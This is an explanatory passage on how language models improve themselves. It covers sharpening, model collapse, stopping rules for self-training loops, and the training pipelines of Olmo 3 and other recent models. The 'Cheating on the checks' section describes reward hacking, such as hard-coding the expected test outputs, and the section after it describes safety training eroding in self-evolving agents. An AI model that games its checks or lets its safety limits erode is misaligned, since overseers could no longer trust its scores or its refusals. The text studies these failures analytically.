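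The gap also shrinks with repeated self-training. When four Qwen-1.5 models trained repeatedly on the GSM8K answers they had accepted, it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every size. In the first round, the two smaller models gained more than their gap allowed because part of their improvement came from learning to put the answer in the required format, not from better reasoning.

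### Sharpening

The gap measures how much a model can gain from its own judgement, but it does not explain why the model had better answers than the ones it gave. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, start from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It implies that training on its own output cannot teach a model a fact it does not already contain, and can only make existing knowledge easier to reach.

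Some of that knowledge is hard to extract because a model writes one token at a time. Suppose the first token has a 60% chance of being "A" and a 40% chance of being "B". If three equally likely answers begin with "A" and only one begins with "B", each "A" answer has a probability of 20% and the "B" answer has 40%. A model that always picks the likeliest next token starts with "A" and misses the most probable answer. Finding that answer can require a long search, although computing the probability of any given answer is easy.

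Huang and colleagues use the term "sharpening" for training that shifts a model towards the answers it already rates highly. In their experiments, they had the model write 50 answers to each prompt, then fine-tuned it on the one with the highest total probability. Compared with picking the most likely token at each step, this raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by 19% on MATH, 12% on logic puzzles and 2% on GSM8K. These are relative increases, measured on the best version saved during training, which makes the gains look somewhat larger.

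The method works only if the best answer appears among the samples. If the model gives that answer a probability of 1%, about 100 samples are usually enough, but at one in a million the search becomes impractical. Huang and colleagues prove that some dependence on this probability is unavoidable in the worst case, although a method that deliberately explores unusual answers can do better under extra assumptions.

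Probability is also an imperfect sign of quality. Short answers tend to be more probable than long ones because an answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which are below 1. On GSM8K, choosing the most probable of many answers made GPT-3.5 less accurate, since it favoured answers that skipped the reasoning. Like repeated majority voting, sharpening reinforces the leading answer even when it is wrong. Once nearly all the probability is on one answer, there is little left to concentrate and the loop stops.

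### What an outside checker adds

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 5% of the time. If it is trained on its own most frequent answer, it will move towards the wrong one. Training only on answers that match an answer key can instead make the right answer more likely than the wrong one. The key supplies information that the model lacked, but each verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, and only about 0.08 bits on average if the model succeeds in 1% of its attempts.

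An outside checker must also be accurate. Song and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model over several rounds, checking its answers in three ways. When the model judged its own answers, it solved more problems within a few attempts but fewer within many (pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k). A judge ten times the model's size led to the same decline. The larger judge still approved some wrong answers, and the model learned to repeat them. There was no decline when answers were checked against the known correct answers.

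### Model collapse

The loops so far filter what the model writes. A simpler loop trains each new model on whatever the previous one produced, which could happen by accident as AI-written text spreads across the web. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, showed that such models first lose rare content and later most of their variety, a process they call model collapse. It happens mainly because a finite sample can miss rare content. If a word makes up one in 1,000 words of a text, a new sample of 1,000 words has a 37% chance of not containing it. A model fitted exactly to that sample would never use the word, and neither would its successors.

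A bell curve with a variance of 1 gives a numerical example of the same process. Each round draws 100 samples from the current curve and fits a new curve to them. The samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the curve's true average, so if the fit divides the sum of squared deviations by 100, the expected variance falls by 1% a round. After 100 rounds, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original.

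Dividing by 99 corrects this bias and keeps the expected variance at 1 in every round, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero. The errors multiply, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99). A typical run loses about 1% a round, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average at 1. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) makes the same point with 10,000 simulated runs and warns that an average over all runs can hide the collapse.

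Collapse takes longer with more data. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) finds that a bell curve repeatedly refitted to n samples of its own output loses its spread after roughly n rounds, so with a million samples it would last about a million rounds. A word that appears 100 times in the original text has at least an 86% chance of surviving 50 rounds. In this model, frequent words survive for a long time, and the early losses are rare names, unusual phrasings and minority opinions.

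Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia articles. They then had it generate a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points in later generations, compared with a score of 34 for the model trained on real articles. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model wrote about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages. The set-up probably exaggerated the effect, because the models generated text by searching for highly probable continuations, which itself reduces variety. When each round kept a random 10% of the original text, the damage was minor.

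### Keeping the real data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that older web text remains available when new models appear. They trained series of small language models on short children's stories. When they replaced the previous data with each model's stories, the loss on held-out stories rose each round. When they instead added the new stories to all the earlier ones, the loss stayed level or fell.

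The larger dataset was not the whole reason. When the researchers replaced the data but let the amount of model-written text grow just as fast, the models still got worse, only more slowly. A simplified mathematical model gives the same ranking. Take the squared error after the first round as 1. If each round i replaces the data, it adds another 1. If the replacement dataset also grows, round i adds 1/i. If everything accumulates, it adds at most 1/i²:

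| Use of data | Squared error after 100 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | 100 | Grows steadily |
| Replace with a growing synthetic dataset | About 5.2 | Grows slowly without limit |
| Keep everything | At most about 1.6 | Never exceeds π²/6 ≈ 1.64 |

A follow-up, *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), points out that this works even if nobody labels which texts came from a model. That matters in practice because AI-written text is hard to detect.

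The result holds only if the original data stays in the training set, and training takes more compute as the data accumulates. With image models, the error still rose slowly under accumulation, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in the language experiment, so it shows the value of keeping the original data, not of human writing in particular.

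Gerstgrasser and colleagues and *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) define collapse differently, which is why their findings seem to conflict. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider collapse avoided if a model's error stays below some limit. *Strong Model Collapse* counts extra error that remains even as the total amount of data grows, and it finds that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. A developer's models could fit both findings, with error that stays below a limit but is always higher than if they had been trained on real data alone. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) likewise concludes that developers who add synthetic text to real data must choose the amount carefully.

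The kind of synthetic text matters too. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that rephrased web text accounted for most of the benefits, while textbook-style text generated from scratch often made models worse, even when mixed with plenty of natural text. Rephrasing keeps the content of a real document, whereas text generated from scratch contains only what the model had already learned.

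Real questions have a similar advantage in fine-tuning. According to *When Does Generating More Help?* (2026), a developer with a fixed budget gains more from a new real question than from another answer to an old one. When training sets were the same size, extra answers to the original questions did better than new questions that a model derived from them. The derived questions had looked useful only because they enlarged the training set.

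### A holistic measure of stalling

Filtered loops can also lose variety, because a filter removes wrong answers but does not restore rare right ones. In a 2024 paper, Ting Wu, Xuefeng Li and Pengfei Liu used the term "self-improvement reversal" for cases where pass@1, the main score, improves while answers become less varied and the model gets worse at unfamiliar kinds of problem.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, tried to detect the trouble earlier, by measuring how much each round's training data differs from the last. They fit a small language model with 160 million weights to the questions and answers of round t − 1, then compute

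Cₜ = average loss on round t − average loss on round t − 1

The learnable information gain, Cₜ, is the small model's loss on the new data minus its loss on the old data. If the loss is 1.2 on the old data and 1.5 on the new, the gain is 0.3, so the new round contains patterns that the old one lacked. If both losses are 1.2, the new round looks like a repeat. Training stops when the gain stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row. When the small model fits the old data perfectly, the gain equals the KL divergence between the two rounds plus the change in entropy, a measure of variety. It can therefore drop below zero when variety shrinks.

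Six loops, all starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, ran for 15 rounds each. In every loop, accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell, and the gain dropped below the threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Four other warning signs, including reward variance and variety of wording, fluctuated without giving a clear signal in the bare loop.

| Method | Best accuracy on MATH, % (round) | After round 15, % | Where the gain rule would stop, % (round) |
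|---|---|---|---|
| Bare loop | 43.0 (4) | 28.9 | 43.0 (4) |
| STaR | 45.4 (9) | 36.4 | 44.9 (6) |
| SPIN | 47.6 (7) | 37.4 | 46.6 (6) |
| Absolute Zero | 48.3 (9) | 41.6 | 47.2 (7) |
| R-Zero | 48.7 (9) | 44.3 | 47.9 (8) |
| R-Diverse | 49.9 (8) | 45.5 | 48.4 (7) |

Stopping early based on the new measure raised the average score from 39.0% to 46.3%. Using accuracy on held-out problems to decide when to stop did slightly better, at 47.0%, so the new measure is mainly useful where no labelled problems exist. It adds only about 2% to the computation for an 8-billion-weight model.

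In the bare loop, the model also found fewer ways to solve a problem. Between the peak and the last round, its chance of solving a problem within eight attempts fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the average number of distinct correct solutions per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4. This happened even though the loop checked answers against the true ones, which had prevented the loss of variety in Song and colleagues' experiment. An accurate checker may therefore delay the decline but not always prevent it over a longer run. Part of the drop could also be due to formatting, because an answer counted only if it matched the reference exactly.

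Wang and colleagues explain the decline with the data-processing inequality. Let X be the skill to learn and Pₜ the model after round t. If nothing from outside enters the loop, then

I(Pₜ₊₁; X) ≤ I(Pₜ; X)

where I is the information that one thing carries about another. This is a ceiling and does not require accuracy to fall. It also does not cover the bare loop, since true answers are outside information. For the fall itself, they argue that a model trained on samples much like its previous ones keeps adding probability to its favourite solutions, until correct but less likely ones disappear.

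They also use the measure during training, in a method called ATRI that gives more weight to unfamiliar examples and stops when the gain runs out. On seven mathematics tests, ATRI averaged 53.6, compared with 52.6 for R-Diverse and 48.9 for R-Zero. Most of ATRI's advantage over the same loop without these controls came from stopping in time.

A high gain is a weaker reason to continue than a low gain is to stop, because new data is not always useful. So when Wang and colleagues added outside problems to a stalled loop, they looked for ones that were both new and similar to those the model got wrong, which raised the average by another 2.1 points. The measure also depends on the task staying the same. When a loop switched from mathematics to programming, the warning came two rounds too late until the researchers refitted the small model.

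### Cheating on the checks

A loop can also keep raising its score by exploiting flaws in the checker. For example, a program that is supposed to sort any list might just store the expected outputs for the five lists in the test suite, which lets it pass every test without sorting anything. Policies exploit learned reward models in a similar way, but in this case the flaw may be a gap in the checker's ordinary code.

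Such a trick can spread quickly. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts use it and always pass, while honest attempts pass 20% of the time. If each round trains the model to imitate the attempts that passed, the ratio of tricks to honest attempts grows fivefold every round:

| Round | Attempts that cheat | Attempts that pass | Attempts that solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 21% | 20% |
| 1 | 5% | 24% | 19% |
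| 2 | 20% | 36% | 16% |
| 3 | 56% | 65% | 9% |
| 4 | 86% | 89% | 3% |

The example assumes perfect imitation and no improvement in honest skill, so the results of real runs will be less clear-cut. It still shows why a rising pass rate is weak evidence of improved skill when the same tests supply the reward.

In self-play, the model that writes the problems can exploit its reward too. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Luke Bailey and colleagues attribute the plateau of long self-play runs to this behavior. In another study Wang and colleagues cite, the rule for selecting which generated problems entered training mattered more for stability than the reward design.

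Developers can make tricks less effective by keeping some tests out of training and by combining checks that fail in different ways. If two checks each let through 10% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, only 1% pass both. Song and colleagues found some support for this when models judged their own answers. For a Qwen-2 model with 1.5 billion weights, two ways of judging gave gaps of 5.3 and 2.8 points, and keeping only answers that passed both gave 7.7. Those tests involved ordinary mistakes, though, while training pushes a policy toward wrong answers that all the checks accept.

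### Erosion of safety training

A reward for correct answers or finished tasks does not measure whether the model still refuses dangerous requests, so safety behaviour can weaken while every measured score improves. In 2025 researchers introduced the term "misevolution" for self-evolution that drifts in unintended, harmful ways. An agent's weights can drift, but so can its memory, tools or workflow, so freezing the weights is not enough to prevent misevolution.

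Wang and colleagues cite two studies of this from 2026. One, by a group that includes several of them, found that a society of self-evolving agents cut off from outside input gradually lost its safety alignment. The other, by Bingyu Yan and colleagues, found that the experiences an agent stores for later use could together weaken the agent's limits on what it would do, even when each was harmless on its own. A filter that inspects stored experiences one at a time would miss this.

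The information argument also applies here if X stands for what people consider acceptable. A closed loop can preserve or lose what the model learned about X in earlier training, but it cannot recover what it has lost without outside information. The argument doesn't establish how quickly this loss occurs, and a short loop might do no noticeable harm. Mixing the original safety examples into every round could help by bringing outside information back in, much as keeping real text limits model collapse. Stopping early may not be enough, because a model could lose some of its safety training well before it stops improving at mathematics, and Wang and colleagues tested their stopping rule only on reasoning, knowledge and programming.

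## How current models combine the stages

Few developers publish everything about how they trained a model. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US non-profit, did so in November 2025 with Olmo 3, releasing the data, code and versions of the model saved during training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the larger reasoning model, which has 32 billion weights, in enough detail to follow its development from web pages to finished answers.

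| Phase | Training data | GPU-hours, approximate |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5.5 trillion tokens | 977,000 |
| Mid-training | Two runs of 100 billion tokens | 37,000 |
| Long-context training | 100 billion tokens | 25,000 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.25 million examples | 37,000 |
| DPO | 200,000 pairs of answers | 18 hours, on 64 GPUs per trial run |
| RLVR | 105,000 prompts | 27,000 |
| Longer RLVR, for Olmo 3.1 | The same prompts | 113,000 |

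The GPU-hours are calculated from the reported days and numbers of chips. The figure for supervised fine-tuning covers four trial runs with different learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each change to the weights). Everything up to the first release took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per chip per hour. These totals exclude the research on smaller models that produced the recipe.

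### Choosing the text

The researchers started with 253 billion web documents. Filters for spam, length and language removed 85% of them, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Classifiers then sorted these into 24 topics, with 20 quality levels in each.

The researchers chose the proportions by training many tiny models, each with 30 million weights and a different mixture of text. They fitted formulas that predict test results from the mixture, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted results. This mixture contained far more science and software than the web does. They also repeated the best pages. In one example, the top 5% of pages on a topic appear seven times and the bottom 40% are left out. The final collection was 76% web pages, 14% academic PDFs and 7% code, with mathematics making up most of the rest.

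### Mid-training

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous Olmo, describes adding specialised data near the end of pre-training. This phase had focused on mathematics, and for Olmo 3, Ai2 extended it to programming and general knowledge. One reason to keep such data for the end is that good sources are often small. A billion tokens of worked mathematics would make up 0.02% of the pre-training data but 1% of a 100-billion-token phase. Task-like data also affects test scores so much that including it earlier in pre-training would make the other sources hard to judge.

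About 27% of the mid-training data was high-quality web text, 20% was code and 19% was mathematics. Questions with answers made up 14%, written-out reasoning 8% and instruction data 6%. The instruction data included the FLAN fine-tuning collection.

The researchers tested each candidate source in a small training run. They continued training a model on 5 billion tokens from the source and 5 billion from the web, then compared it with a model given 10 billion web tokens. Multiple-choice questions made from Reddit discussions, for example, raised the MMLU score from 55.6 to 58.8 but lowered GSM8K from 22.4 to 21.2. Larger tests showed the same kind of trade-off. A model trained on a mixture that left out general questions and instructions in favour of mathematics, code and reasoning scored 60.8 in mathematics, compared with 57.3 for the final mixture, but 69.6 on multiple-choice questions outside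 science, compared with 77.4 for the final mixture.

Reasoning and instruction data improved test scores even before any post-training. In an earlier mixture, including them raised the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7 without increasing the number of tokens, and every other group of tests also improved. But when the instruction data contained the special markers that separate turns in a chat, the model printed those markers in its answers. The scoring program could not read these answers, and the GSM8K score fell from 49 to zero, so the researchers replaced the markers with blank lines.

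The final model's weights are the average of those from two runs that differed only in their random seed. The runs scored 66.8 and 65.4 in mathematics, and the averaged model scored 69.7, up from 48.4 before mid-training. Programming rose from 29.8 to 39.7 and MMLU from 71.7 to 76.9.

These are large gains for so little text, but some of the data closely resembled the tests. The researchers had models write 100 variations of each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH to improve results on that benchmark. They also searched the mid-training data for copies of test questions and found complete test sets in some existing collections. Removing the copies lowered scores on some tests, such as the reading test DROP, but not on GSM8K.

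### Long documents

Until this point, Olmo 3 could take in 8,192 tokens at once, which is too few for a long report or a long chain of reasoning. The next phase extended this context window to 65,536 tokens. About a third of the training text came from long academic documents and the rest from the mid-training mixture. Scores on ordinary tasks fell by 0.8 points with this mix, compared with 2.5 points in a trial with the proportions reversed.

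Long documents rarely contain questions that require the whole text, so the researchers had OLMo 2 write such questions and inserted them into the documents. One type was about how often certain words occurred in a section. On RULER, a test of finding and combining information, the resulting model scored 96.1 with 4,000 tokens of input and 79.7 with 65,000. The extension also lowered the mathematics score from 69.7 to 61.4.

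### Three kinds of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to write out long reasoning before it answers. The worked answers for this training came mainly from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Programs checked the answers where possible, for instance by running code against tests.

After this phase, more imitation no longer helped. In a trial with a 7-billion-weight version, further fine-tuning on answers from Qwen3 32B lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5. The researchers then paired the same answers with much worse ones from Qwen3 0.6B and trained on the pairs with DPO, which raised the average to 72.9. The gain seems to come from the contrast within each pair, because the better answers were no longer good enough for the model to improve by copying them.

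The last phase was reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty. Programs checked mathematics answers, code and whether responses followed instructions such as word limits. For general chat, Qwen3 32B acted as the judge, so only part of the reward was strictly verifiable. In single runs, the smaller model averaged 71.9 when reinforcement learning directly followed supervised fine-tuning and 74.1 when DPO was added in between.

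| Test of the 32B model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | After longer RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, mathematics | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench, precise instructions | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2, chat | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

Ai2 trained Olmo 3.1, shown in the last column, for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, according to its public announcement, *Olmo 3*. Scores were still rising when the team ran out of computing power. The chat score, however, ended where it had been after supervised fine-tuning. The IFBench score jumped partly because the training prompts used constraints from a companion set made for that benchmark.

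Ai2 trained two other kinds of model from the same base models. Olmo 3 Instruct goes through the same three steps but answers without long reasoning, and Olmo 3 RL-Zero skips supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

### Different orders and merged specialists

Other developers order the phases differently. According to Ettinger and colleagues, Meta extended Llama 3.1's context window before mid-training, Alibaba extended Qwen 3's after it, and the makers of GLM 4.5 waited until after supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek's newest models can already handle a million tokens by the end of pre-training.

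*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models that DeepSeek pre-trained on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. The larger has 1.6 trillion weights but, because it is a mixture-of-experts model, uses only 49 billion of them for each token.

In post-training, DeepSeek then trains a separate copy of the base model for each of several areas, including mathematics, programming, agent tasks and instruction following. Each copy goes through supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. These specialists are complete models, unlike the "experts" inside a mixture-of-experts model. Finally, a single model learns from all of them through on-policy distillation.

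Here the model in training, the student, writes the text itself instead of copying a teacher's:

1. The student answers a prompt, for example a geometry problem.
2. At each position in that answer, the teacher calculates its own probabilities for the next token.
3. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The loss is the reverse KL divergence. With Pₜ(v) as the student's probability for token v at position t and qₜ(v) as the teacher's, it is

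loss = Σₜ Σᵥ Pₜ(v) log( Pₜ(v) / qₜ(v) )

If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 1%, that token adds 1.96 to the loss. If the probabilities are reversed, it adds about −0.04. The student therefore learns mainly to avoid what the teacher would not write, and it can miss some of the teacher's good alternatives with little penalty.

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, this method trains a model to continue from its own mistakes, because the teacher corrects text that the student wrote. The teacher also gives a correction at every token, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives one reward for a complete answer. The method requires a good teacher in every subject, so the developer trains the specialists first. DeepSeek's training therefore ends with a form of imitation, after reinforcement learning, while Olmo 3's ends with reinforcement learning.

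Averaging weights, as Ai2 did, is a way to merge models that takes less compute. Marin, an open development project, combined averaging with several other methods in Snowball, a mixture-of-experts model with 67 billion weights that it released in October 2026. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that the team pre-trained Snowball on 10 trillion tokens and then produced more than 100 post-trained versions. The released model's ancestry includes 14 of them, connected by 15 steps of supervised fine-tuning, RLVR, preference training and merging. Most of these 14 versions were worse than their predecessors on at least one benchmark, even though each generation improved overall.

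Snowball's post-training is therefore a branching process in which stages recur. The resulting model is roughly as good as OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. Its average rank across the project's benchmarks was 8.13, compared with 8.93 for GPT-OSS (lower is better), and differences below 4.14 are not statistically significant. Feuer puts Snowball nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. The project is a useful record of how a small team works, but larger companies may work differently.

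### How much computing power each stage takes

For Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning and RLVR took about 6% of the GPU-hours in the table, or about 15% with the longer run for Olmo 3.1. InstructGPT's share was less than 2%, and SemiAnalysis estimates a share of 55% for Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026.

These figures measure different things, and the last is an outside estimate, but pre-training's share of computing power is clearly falling. Companies are not necessarily doing less pre-training, though. Even with the steep drop in share that SemiAnalysis estimates, the amount of pre-training would stay the same if total computing power grew almost tenfold.

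Generating answers takes up much of the time in reinforcement learning. In a typical step of Olmo 3's training, generating a batch of answers took 1,000 seconds and updating the weights took 125. Answers averaged more than 14,000 tokens, and the chips that updated the weights were idle three-quarters of the time. In agent tasks, the system also has to wait for tools and software to respond. MiniMax's *Forge* (2026) describes a training system for agent tasks that works with different kinds of agent software, and credits large-scale reinforcement learning for the abilities of the company's M2.5 model.

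Reinforcement learning can now use more compute than the pre-training of early models did. Olmo 3.1's reinforcement learning took 26 days on 224 GPUs, while BERT's pre-training took four days on 64 older chips.

### Model-made data in every phase

People wrote most of Olmo 3's pre-training text, but models influenced its selection. The researchers trained their quality classifier to favour pages that resemble good examples, some from UltraChat and WildChat, two collections of conversations with AI models. A web page was therefore more likely to be selected if it read somewhat like a chatbot's answer.

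Olmo 3's researchers label more than half of its mid-training tokens synthetic. These include FLAN, which consists largely of human-made datasets put into templates, but models wrote or rewrote most of the rest. OLMo 2 wrote tasks for the long-context phase. Other models wrote nearly all the answers used in supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and in the last phase Olmo 3 learned from its own answers.

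Very little of this training is self-evolution. Before RLVR, the model-generated data came almost entirely from other models, including QwQ, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so training on it is better described as distillation. The model improved through its own attempts only during RLVR.

Developers do not yet agree on whether to use model-written text in pre-training. Ettinger and colleagues tested several sets of synthetic text from Nvidia's Nemotron collection and kept only the question-and-answer pairs, because the others did worse than natural web pages. Microsoft AI (2026) used no model-written data to pre-train MAI-Thinking-1 and tried to remove AI-generated pages from its sources. It then emphasised science, mathematics and code in mid-training, and used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason and respond.

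### The "full circle" argument

Today's training uses so much task-like data that it may seem closer to BERT's than to GPT-3's, as Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) argue in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*. GPT-3 could handle a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Now, they argue, researchers publish a hard benchmark, developers build training data and reinforcement-learning tasks that resemble it, and scores rise within a year or so. This is close to fine-tuning BERT on examples from the same source as the test. Olmo 3's variations on MATH problems and its practice for IFBench fit this description well.

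Hassid and colleagues also acknowledge differences. BERT needed a separate copy for each task, while a single modern model handles many tasks. DeepSeek also trains separate copies as specialists, but then combines them through distillation.

To test how much post-training depends on pre-training, Hassid and colleagues prepared three versions of Qwen2.5 at each of four model sizes. One had random weights, one was briefly pre-trained on 10 billion tokens, and one was the ordinary base model, pre-trained on 18 trillion tokens. They then fine-tuned every version on about 100 billion tokens of either mathematics or programming problems with worked solutions.

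| Test and model size | No pre-training | 10 billion tokens | 18 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 7B | 42.7 | 50.7 | 67.0 |
| Four mathematics competitions, 1.5B | 24.7 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
| Four mathematics competitions, 7B | 27.1 | 39.2 | 47.9 |
| Four mathematics competitions, 14B | 29.0 | 42.2 | 44.8 |
| LiveCodeBench V5, 14B | 51.0 | 53.9 | 60.3 |

A 7-billion-weight model without any pre-training solved 43% of the problems on AIME 2024. In the best case, shown in the fourth row, a short pre-training on less than 0.1% of the usual tokens closed 84% of the gap between no pre-training and full pre-training (13.2 of 15.8 points). The same short pre-training made the 1.5-billion-weight models worse, and on AIME 2024 the 7-billion-weight model still scored 16 points below the fully pre-trained one.

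Hassid and colleagues conclude that post-training works mainly by fitting a model to the kind of data on which developers will test it, and that it depends less on pre-training than people had thought. The second claim has a serious problem, because DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, which had both been through extensive pre-training, wrote the solutions in the training data. The model that started from random weights learned everything it knew about English, algebra and checking its work from those solutions, apart from what it learned from the questions, which came from a web forum.

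The experiment therefore shows that a student model can skip pre-training if it learns from pre-trained teachers. However, fine-tuning on one hundred billion tokens of fluent explanation, with the same loss as pre-training, comes close to pre-training on a narrow, model-written collection. Since every run used solutions from the same sources, the results can't isolate the effect of the teachers' own pre-training. A fairer test would vary the teachers, for example by using solutions from people or from models with much less pre-training.

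Pre-training is harder to avoid without a teacher, because reinforcement learning needs some correct answers to reward, and a model with random weights would almost never give one. Hassid and colleagues agree that pre-training remains critical. They chose mathematics and programming partly because these subjects need little knowledge of the world. A student without pre-training would probably do much worse on history or medicine, unless its fine-tuning data covered those subjects.

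The evidence is stronger for the first part, that post-training fits models to particular kinds of task. Even after full pre-training, models fine-tuned on programming scored almost zero on mathematics, and vice versa. But the answer format may explain some of these low scores. The 7-billion-weight base model scored 4.2% on MATH-500 when it had to put its answer in a box, and 61.8% when the scoring program looked for the answer anywhere in the text. A model trained only to write programs might fail the boxed-answer test even if it could still do some mathematics. Each model was also fine-tuned on just one subject, whereas developers normally mix many.

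Olmo 3 offers some evidence that targeted training can also improve results on tests it did not target. Its developers set aside four benchmarks and did not test the base model on them before release. The 32-billion-weight base model beat its OLMo 2 counterpart on all four, scoring 21.8 against 8.2 in programming, 29.6 against 22.0 in mathematics, 77.6 against 64.6 in reasoning and 49.7 against 46.9 in general knowledge. Better web text may account for part of the gains. The benchmarks also test familiar kinds of skill, and do not measure the ability to learn an unfamiliar task without further training by the developer, which is what Hassid and colleagues most want from future models.
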